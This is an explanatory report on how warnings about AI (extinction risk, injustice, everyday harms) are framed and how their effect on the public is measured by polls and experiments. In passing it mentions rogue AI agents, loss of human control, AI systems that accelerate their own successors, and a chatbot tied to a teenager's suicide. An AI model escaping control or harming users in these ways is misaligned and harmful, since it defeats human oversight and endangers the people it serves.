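# Existential risk or injustice: which warnings about AI move the public

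## Two ways to warn the public about AI

People who want governments to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) hope that worried voters will press politicians for rules, but they disagree about which warnings will move voters to do so. Some lead with the chance that AI will end humanity. Others lead with discrimination and the growing power of a few companies, and a third group prefers familiar dangers, such as job loss or harm to children. Since 2023 they have also argued in public over whether one kind of warning undermines another.

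Two texts show how much warnings about AI can differ. In a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The other text is *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion article in Scientific American by Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Hanna and Bender begin with wrongful arrests and go on to "routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care".

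| | Center for AI Safety | Hanna and Bender in Scientific American |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Future AI systems could cause human extinction | AI products on the market already lead to discrimination, false information and wage theft |
| Victim | All of humanity | Particular people: Black and Indigenous families under heavier policing, the poor, gig workers, artists |
| Culprit | Nobody in particular | Companies that sell the systems, and employers and agencies that use them |
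| Remedy | Global action on the scale of the effort against nuclear war | Policy that rests on sound research into present harms |

The two warnings differ most on who is to blame. The extinction statement blames no one, which made it easier for company chiefs to sign. Hanna and Bender blame those chiefs' companies. They argue that the companies use talk of extinction to steer regulators toward "imaginary scenarios" and away from what their products already do.

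### Frames, wrongs and losses

Communication researchers call this kind of choice a frame. Robert Entman's "Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm" (1993), which is still widely cited, defines framing as picking out some aspects of an issue and making them stand out, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. A frame need not contain anything false. Two campaigners can agree on every fact about AI and still frame it differently if one talks about the next decade's systems and the other about last year's arrests.

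The sociologist William Gamson asked which frames lead ordinary people to act together. In *Talking Politics* (1992), he found three components in the frames of social movements: injustice, agency (the sense that joint action can change things) and identity (a "we" with interests opposed to some "they"). An injustice frame involves moral indignation, which is more emotional than a judgement that something is unfair. To feel it, people must believe that a person, company or government agency is partly to blame for the suffering, whether through malice, greed or indifference. Gamson argued that people who trace their troubles to bad luck or impersonal forces tend to accept them and make the best of things.

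Public debate about AI often mixes three kinds of message. An existential-risk message is a warning that AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control. An injustice message is a warning that AI wrongs identifiable groups, or serves the powerful at other people's expense, and it includes someone to hold responsible. An everyday-harm message is a warning about a familiar loss, such as a job or a child's safety, and need not accuse anyone.

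Warnings about work show most clearly how injustice differs from everyday harm. A speaker who says "AI may take your job" describes a loss, which the listener may see as a misfortune, while one who says that the powerful are using AI against you accuses someone of a wrong. Hanna and Bender take the second approach, writing that employers lay people off from stable jobs and then rehire them at lower pay to correct the machines' output. PauseAI, an international group campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI, advises its speakers in *Core Messaging and Talking Points* to mention AI "replacing customer service jobs", a phrase that leaves out the employer. The same layoffs could be described either way, so an experiment on one wording is weak evidence about the other.

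A warning about extinction can also include an accusation. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes describe some companies and states as "prepared to gamble everyone's lives" for a chance of winning the race. In October 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that objects to the focus on extinction, used almost the same words in a roundtable summary, writing of companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy" (AI Now Institute, 2026). The size of the feared harm and whether anyone is blamed for it vary separately, so a study that compares an extinction message with an injustice message may be changing both at once.

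Existential-risk messages often include a "probability of doom", or p(doom), which is a person's own estimate of the chance that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nobody can calculate it from past frequencies, because the event has never happened. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) connects the term with a survey of machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. Two people's figures are comparable only if they cover the same period and rest on the same assumptions. One reader who commented on the 2024 communications strategy of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, guessed that several people there put the figure above 80 percent for this century if there is no global pause. The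 reader's own figure was below 20 percent.

### How the dispute became public

Hoes and Gilardi trace the complaint that misguided fears about AI waste resources back to at least 2016. The complaint reached a wide audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

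The letter raised a wider range of concerns than its reputation suggests. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to build minds that might replace humanity, and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". They wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and they wanted companies to be liable for harm from AI. The first source they cited as evidence of risk was a 2021 paper called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The paper uses "stochastic parrot" to describe a language model as a program that strings words together by probability, without grasping what they mean.

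The researchers who wrote the paper did not welcome the citation. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters for *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied jointly on 31 March in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They listed three present harms: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data for the profit of a few firms, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The victims they named included immigrants at "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, and artists whose work companies had taken. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the very distant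 future. They objected to phrases like "powerful digital minds" because, they argued, such language shifts blame from the builders to the machine.

Gebru and colleagues claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which is somewhat overstated because it mentions propaganda, jobs and liability. They had a stronger case about victims and culprits, since the signatories described an out-of-control race between laboratories but mentioned no one whom a company had already wronged. Both groups favour tools to label synthetic media, and both reject the idea that technology executives should decide these matters alone.

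The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* two months later. Goudarzi (2023) reported that day that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed it. In the preamble, the Center explained that it kept the text short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because a public list would let experts see how many others shared that concern. In its press release, though not in the statement itself, the Center also called it crucial to deal with harms that people already feel.

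Objections came the same day. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) criticised the statement for turning attention toward possible long-term risks and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the website of the machine-learning group fast.ai, argued that a global "priority" ought to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, it argued, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to national governments.

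In late June the editors of *Nature* sided with the critics and, in their headline, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price quotes and attacks their editorial at length in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He reports that the editors called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering" and held that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms, since it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Hanna and Bender made the same charge in an article that *Scientific American* printed in its February 2024 issue under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

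Researchers now use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the claim that talk of AI catastrophe lowers concern about the harm AI does now. The critics of 2023 made several claims at once. They argued that extinction talk might lower the public's concern about bias, and that it might draw regulators' attention or funders' money away from present harms even if public concern didn't change. They also argued that it might flatter AI companies by making their products look more powerful than they are. A survey of the public can test only the claim about public concern, and Hoes and Gilardi later found no consistent sign of distraction there.

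### Who leads with what

Groups that share a belief about AI can still disagree about what to tell the public. The Seismic Foundation, for example, agrees with MIRI that AI could cause human extinction but gives campaigners the opposite advice.

MIRI gives the bluntest warning. On its About page, it calls human extinction "the default outcome" if companies build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved the alignment problem (making such systems reliably act on human values). It wants AI development to stop until then. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI gives three reasons for not softening the message: plenty of other organisations already put out a diluted version, audiences can tell when someone is managing them, and the measures it wants are so drastic that only the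 full message could motivate them.

Nate Soares, a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the last of these reasons in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He asks why people who really believed that AI was about to kill everyone would propose a law that requires annual reports. His example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that was vetoed. Soares thinks politicians took it for ordinary industry regulation because its supporters had not been frank about extinction. A friend of his who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed, and Soares concedes that what happened fits both views. His other evidence is the warm response to the book from prominent early readers, including five of the seven national-security professionals its authors approached. These readers are a small and unusual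 group, so their response is weak evidence of how voters would react.

ControlAI, which briefs legislators in several countries, applies the principle to policy as well as to speech. It seeks a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and declines to support measures that leave the extinction risk unchanged, including moratoriums on data centres. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) argues that countries will have to commit money, political will and diplomatic leverage to stop superintelligence, and that they will do so only if they understand what it threatens.

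PauseAI shares these two groups' aims but takes a softer approach. In its *Core Positions*, it says that disinformation, bias and job displacement are genuine risks, and warns that addressing only today's harms would be "a fundamental error". In its guide for speakers, PauseAI advises them to start with what listeners already see, such as AI that writes emails, rather than with science fiction, and then to say that far more powerful systems are on the way. Da Rui and Fournes want a bloc of voters who care specifically about catastrophic risk. They keep their distance from general anti-AI feeling, which they fear could divert the movement or associate it with violence.

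DAIR and AI Now lead with injustice and corporate power. DAIR's founder, Timnit Gebru, was among those who answered the pause letter. They argued that the people who build and deploy AI are accountable for it, that regulation should force them to be open about their data and models, and that the people AI affects most should have a say. These arguments are still the core of the case. AI Now puts more weight on political economy. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) address everyone who opposes corporate consolidation, economic injustice, "tech oligarchy" and authoritarianism, and warn that they must contend with the AI industry or lose. Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, also has a tactical reason. In *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, Kak argues that government policy will not change unless people build power from below, and that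 to do this they must see AI as something that affects their "material lives".

AI Now has kept this position through 2026, as fears about AI safety grew. In November its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from what AI Now calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and pointed to established risk assessment methods in other fields. The organisation therefore treats safety as a real concern but disputes who gets to define it.

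The case for everyday harms comes mainly from the Seismic Foundation and its partners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) observe that years of prominent extinction warnings have produced no mass mobilisation, and offer three psychological explanations: people push away reminders of their own death; they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapidly improving AI feels unreal to them; and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Any parent can relate to news of a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until such stories reached the press in August 2025. In their message test, messages about jobs and children did best.

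Most of that psychology comes from research on other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care, so applying it to AI is an inference. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge a possible counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion although it was about mass death in a nuclear war. They answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They also hope for spillover, meaning that laws won by campaigning on everyday harms would reduce catastrophic risk as well. MIRI and ControlAI doubt that this would happen. A voter can want safer chatbots for children without asking anyone to stop building superintelligence.

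Some writers reject the choice. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price argues more generally, from risk management, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests that figure as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. By that standard, even a p(doom) far below 5 percent would be alarming. To the objection that this rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster, Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are nowhere near tiny. Price does not conclude that present harms should wait, since the same institutions will have to govern both and early decisions constrain later ones.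 This advice concerns where governments and researchers should put their effort, and it does not settle what a campaigner with half a minute of a voter's time should mention first.

Since its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute has moved toward combining the two warnings. In October 2023 it and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a letter on "both present harms and emerging threats". Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 covers both the replacement of people and the concentration of power in unaccountable institutions.

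## What counts as moving the public, and how it is measured

Warnings about AI convince some people that it is dangerous without worrying them much. Others become worried but don't want any particular law, or want one but never mention it to a politician. Campaigners tend to describe any of these changes as moving the public, so two studies that seem to contradict each other may have measured different things.

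This report distinguishes five outcomes. Belief is what people think is true, such as how likely a catastrophe is or whether AI companies deserve trust. Worry is how concerned people say they are when a pollster asks about AI. Priority is how high they rank AI among public problems. Policy support is whether they favour a given rule. Action is what they do, such as signing a petition, giving money, writing to a legislator or changing their vote.

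### American opinion in late 2026

Polls from September 2026 give a US figure for every outcome except action. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers belief, worry and policy support. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers priority, using a survey of 1,502 registered voters.

| Outcome | Question, in short | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
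| Belief | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 53% more harm, 34% more good | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Worry | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Priority | Which of these 13 issues do you care about? | AI came last | Gold |
| Policy support | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
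| Action | Did you sign, give, write or vote because of AI? | No comparable national figure | |

The 73 percent who are very or somewhat concerned about human survival do not all fear the same thing. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. People can also be concerned about a disaster without expecting one, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can reasonably be very concerned about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and other studies in which the public considered catastrophe unlikely.

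Only 24 percent of Americans have a lot of trust or some trust in the people who run AI companies, and 45 percent have none. An injustice message that blames these companies therefore reaches an audience that already distrusts the people who run them.

A poll that lets respondents call every goal important can make AI look like a high priority when it is not. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes such a poll, conducted by Associated Press-NORC with 2,140 adults. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. When respondents have to choose between issues, AI ranks low. Half the voters in Gold's survey thought AI was moving too fast, and they still put it last. The survey's client was a new organisation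 founded by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom the AI industry had tried to defeat. The organisation had no obvious reason to want AI to rank low, which makes the result more credible. Just before the November midterm elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) likewise reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

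People who rank AI low among public problems can still feel strongly about it. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI is that it will take jobs, including his own. On a list of public problems, he might well tick "the economy" rather than AI. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. The researchers concluded that people see AI as one of a larger set of pressures that make life less stable. If so, AI's rank understates how much voters care about its effects on them.

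### What a poll can and cannot show

An opinion poll measures the level of an opinion at one moment. Pollsters draw a sample, give everyone in it the same questions and answer options, and then weight the replies so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. The first thing to check is how they found their respondents. For a probability sample, pollsters choose whom to contact at random, whereas anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed in an opt-in poll that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when the Pew Research Center put the question to a probability-based panel.

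Even a probability sample has a margin of error. For 2,140 people chosen at random, it would be about 2.1 points either way. AP-NORC reports 2.9 because weighting adds uncertainty. A change of one or two points between two such polls could therefore easily be due to sampling error.

Wording also affects the results. Roser compared five probability surveys of general attitudes to AI and found more negative than positive answers in all of them, but the size of the gap depended on the answer options. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 percent of people chose, leaving 52 percent more concerned than excited and 9 percent more excited than concerned. Questions about the pace of AI show a similar pattern. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports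 almost the same share for too quickly, 63 percent, but only 19 percent for the right pace and 2 percent for too slowly, with 16 percent not sure. The polls were seven months apart, so part of the difference may be a real change, but people without a firm view seem to choose "about right" when "not sure" isn't an option.

No poll can show what caused an opinion. Quinnipiac conducted its poll after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. The 73 percent it found might reflect those warnings, years of campaigning, or people's own experience with chatbots.

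### The ceiling

With 86 percent already in favour of independent safety standards, a message that persuaded everyone else could add only 14 points. A good message that persuaded one in ten of the remaining people would add 1.4 points. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, and it can make a strong message look weak. If a study finds no rise in support for safety standards, the message may have been ineffective, or it may have reached people who already agreed with it.

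Support for bolder policies has more room to grow. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Persuading one in ten of the other 70 percent to back a stop would add 7 points. The ceiling is therefore a bigger problem in tests of support for standards and audits than in tests of support for what PauseAI or MIRI want. Worry also has some room to grow, because about half of the 73 percent are only "somewhat" concerned.

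Warnings have the most room to move the public on priority and action. Politicians can safely ignore a rule that 86 percent of voters like if almost none of them would change their vote over it. Voters also lack an obvious party to reward. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about four in ten Americans trust neither the Democrats nor the Republicans on AI. The truck driver in their article said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is worried but lacks what Gamson called agency, so a message that increased his worry might not lead him to act.

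### Survey experiments

A survey experiment can show what a message causes. Researchers randomly assign people to groups and show each group a different message, except for a control group, which sees nothing or a placebo on another subject. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so the gap between their answers is an estimate of the message's effect. If 60 percent of the control group support a law and 64 percent of those who read a warning do, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. Hoes and Gilardi, at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis this way.

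An opt-in panel is less of a problem in an experiment than in a poll, because any slant will be the same in every group. Dropouts are a greater danger. If a frightening video drives away its most sceptical viewers, the ones who remain will look persuaded. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, checked for this in a large archive of advertising experiments whose control groups watched public service announcements on subjects such as texting while driving. In the 22 experiments with complete records, about 4 percent of people dropped out after seeing a video, and only one experiment showed a clear effect of the video on who stayed.

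The measured effect of a message depends on what the control group sees. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, tested four messages that people had rated as persuasive. People who saw any of the four were more willing to follow health advice than people who saw no message, but none of the four consistently did better than a standard public health message. Comparing each one only with no message would have made all four look successful without showing which to use. Similarly, to find out whether a campaign should lead with extinction or injustice, researchers have to compare the two messages with each other.

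Comparing two messages takes many more people than measuring the effect of one, because the difference between them is usually smaller than the effect of either. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is close to evenly split and one message beats another by one percentage point, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 500 in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. Finding no significant difference in a small experiment therefore doesn't mean that two messages work equally well.

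Testing many messages creates the opposite problem. By convention, researchers call a result significant if luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. If they test 18 useless messages independently by that rule, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 60 percent. The COVID-19 research may have produced such a false alarm when a message that appealed to reciprocity beat the standard one in one study, but not two weeks later under nearly identical conditions.

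Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence. For example, five messages might have p-values (the probability of seeing so large a gap by luck alone) of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, four count as successes because their p-values are below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.01, and only one message passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 in turn, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold, so three messages pass. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5 percent or less. Both corrections work only if researchers count every test they ran, which is one reason to register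 the plan in advance.

Persuasion also fades. Most survey experiments measure opinion within minutes of the message, while a legislature may vote months later. An effect of 4 points that halved every week would be down to a quarter of a point after four weeks. To measure how quickly an effect fades, researchers have to survey the same people again. Outside the experiment, people also hear competing messages. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of research on public support for policies, concludes that existing studies cannot estimate effects in settings where people hear several conflicting messages. In that review, evidence that a policy doesn't work lowered support about as much as evidence that it works raised it. An AI campaign could have much less effect than it did in testing if its opponents respond.

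### MaxDiff

In a MaxDiff test, each person sees a few messages at a time and picks the most and the least compelling, then does the same with another set. Trippenbach and colleagues used the method on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. On average, each person saw each message about 3.3 times, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample.

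The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores sum to zero. Unless all the messages tie, at least one will score below zero, even if every message persuades people.

In an example with invented numbers, a hundred people see the same four messages once and make their picks. Researchers then test the messages in a separate survey experiment, in which 60 percent of the control group support an AI law.

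| Message | Best picks | Worst picks | MaxDiff score | Support for the law in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | +55 | 64% |
| B | 20 | 15 | +5 | 63% |
| C | 15 | 20 | −5 | 65% |
| D | 5 | 60 | −55 | 64% |

Messages A and D are at opposite ends of the ranking, yet each raises support by 4 points. This can happen because a pick shows which message someone found more compelling, but not by how much. People may also find D unpleasant or badly written and still take in its content.

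Trippenbach and colleagues give good reasons for using MaxDiff. When people rate messages one by one, many give high marks to everything, and ranking 18 messages at once is tiring. Forced choices separate the messages clearly and show how far apart they are. But the scale has no natural zero, so it measures each message only relative to the others. Their test also had no control group, so extinction's last place cannot show that extinction messages fail to persuade.

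Research on other subjects supports this caution. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that messages people view favourably often persuade them too, but that making people like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes. MaxDiff is best used to narrow a long list of messages to a few that an experiment can test.

### Dial tests

A dial test measures which sentences in a speech people like. A moderator gathers a group, often a few dozen people, gives each person a dial or an on-screen slider, and plays the speech. People turn the dial up when they approve and down when they don't. Software averages the positions second by second and draws a line alongside the text of the speech. Afterwards the moderator usually asks people to explain the peaks and dips. Engagious, an American research firm, has run dial tests on warnings about AI.

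The method is useful for editing, since one clumsy phrase may spoil a good argument, but it is poor evidence about the public. The groups are small, there is usually no control group, and the line records approval from moment to moment. A grim fact may push the line down and still change minds an hour later. A dip may also be a reaction to whatever came just before it. Hewitt and colleagues say that focus groups in general can provide insight but may not reliably show which strategy has the larger effect.

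### What people say and what they do

Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Answering takes little effort, and people are poor judges of their own future behaviour. Giving them a real action to take and recording whether they take it is more reliable.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured petition signing in experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked with a chatbot about something neutral. Those who said they were willing to sign could enter their name and email address on a separate website,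 and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

The researchers then checked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, where 1 would be a perfect match. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. With so few data points, and with all eight strategies doing well on signing, the analysis could have missed a moderate link. The participants were also paid and had long conversations, unlike someone who scrolls past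 a warning. Even so, the result gives campaigners good reason not to assume that the most persuasive message will also get the most signatures.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. If the same holds for AI, a campaign for safety standards can gain little more by persuading people and a great deal by mobilising the 86 percent who already agree. A test that measured only policy support would not detect that gain.

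### Can experts pick the winner?

Much of the dispute over AI warnings rests on professional judgement about what voters will respond to. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested such judgement in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment and asked 1,524 practitioners to predict the results. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups. They did barely better than chance, as did more than 21,000 members of the public, who also expected much larger effects than the messages had. After the researchers adjusted for this overestimate, the practitioners were not meaningfully better than the public, and neither long experience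 nor expertise in the issue helped.

Experts did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, although all groups overestimated the effects. Because it tested only seven messages on one subject, that study is weaker evidence about politics than one covering 21 issues. In AI campaigns, Soares's confidence in frank talk about extinction and the Seismic Foundation's confidence in messages about everyday harms are therefore both hypotheses, however experienced the people who hold them are.

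Hewitt and colleagues looked for a general theory of persuasion that worked. They used 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaign organisations ran in 2018 and 2020, testing 617 advertisements on about half a million respondents. They analysed every eligible experiment on the testing company's platform, so campaigns could not leave out advertisements that failed. The average advertisement shifted voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The researchers measured these effects immediately after respondents saw the advertisements and expect much smaller ones in real campaigns.

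It was common for an advertisement to be 50 percent more or less effective than the average. But the features that strategists argue about, such as anger, enthusiasm, new facts, testimonials or ordinary people as speakers, did not reliably predict which advertisements worked better. Of 39 comparisons the researchers could make across elections, only one gave a consistent, statistically significant result. Pushier advertisements improved opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, though they did not reliably win votes.

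All of these advertisements were for or against candidates, and most voters' views of candidates depend on party loyalty. Opinions about AI are less settled, so messages might have larger effects. Hewitt's MIT thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?* (2022), also covers policy issues and similarly concludes that campaign messages have minimal effects on average, but that the effects vary widely. Campaigns can respond by repeatedly testing their own messages. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost at about $2.50 per respondent and calculate that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10 to 13 percent of its media budget on experiments. They also found that what worked in one election often failed in the next. A 2025 test of messages about AI may likewise be out of date for an audience that has since heard about rogue agents.

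## What messages about human extinction do

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about extinction fail for reasons that better writing cannot fix. They suggest that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such warnings, and that people who already work on AI safety are unusual because the warnings moved them to act. They blame the three habits of mind described earlier: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and disengage from dangers that have no link to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that this holds for AI. Some of the research they rely on is solid, but the research on avoiding reminders of death, which they put first, is the weakest.

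### Reminders of death

The argument about death comes from terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. They argued that people protect themselves from the distress of knowing they will die by believing in a culture that gives life meaning and by feeling that they meet its standards. A reminder of death, which psychologists call mortality salience, should make people defend their beliefs and self-esteem more fiercely. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to catch people's attention and then set off these defences, leading most people to dismiss it.

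For thoughts of death to make a warning about human extinction backfire, the warning must make readers think of their own deaths, those thoughts must make them defensive, and the defensiveness must turn them against the message.

Psychologists can prompt people to think about death. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) had about 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Some participants then filled in the missing letters of words such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death came up with more death-related words, especially when they did the word task straight away. But they had just described what would happen to them as they physically died, which is much more demanding than reading a headline about AI.

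The evidence that thinking about death makes people defensive is poor. In a classic 1994 experiment, Americans who imagined their own deaths expressed more pro-American views than Americans who imagined watching television. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, tried to reproduce this result in 17 laboratories with 1,550 people. Some of the laboratories used a procedure that experts on the theory had approved, but the result did not reappear under any of the conditions tested. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with no effect.

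Defenders of the theory objected that Klein and colleagues had departed from their registered plan, which the defenders read as requiring at least 40 people in each group at each laboratory. When the defenders excluded the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of exclusion rules, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

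Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, also report a set of failed replications, whose pooled effects did not differ significantly from zero. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, is more favorable to the theory. It concludes that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that most were too small to be reliable and many individual findings may be spurious. Mortality salience may therefore matter in some settings, but the effect is not reliable enough to rule out a campaign message.

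Researchers have also tested whether mentioning death weakens a warning. A meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, *Appealing to Fear* (2015), pooled studies of frightening messages on subjects from smoking to drunk driving. In 89 of the 248 samples, the messages explicitly mentioned death. Terror management theory implies that mentioning death makes a message less effective when it asks people to give up something that supports their self-esteem. The data did not support that prediction or two others the researchers drew from the theory.

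*Fear and Death* (2013), a conference paper reporting another meta-analysis, was more favourable to the theory, but its results give campaigners no reason to avoid the subject of death. When messages offered an effective response to the danger, those that mentioned death openly were more persuasive than those that only hinted at it. The messages that backfired were those that hinted at death and offered little response to the danger.

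Even if the theory were right, its prediction for AI would be unclear. According to the theory, people reminded of death cling to what they already believe. Many Americans already distrust AI companies and expect AI to do more harm than good, so a reminder of death might strengthen those views.

### Exponential growth

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is much better established. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments from 1975 onwards, including one from 2021 in which highly educated people showed the bias even though they knew about it. For example, something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same absolute increase every six months will predict that it grows only elevenfold.

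Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Readers who project past progress forward in a straight line will find its dates absurd.

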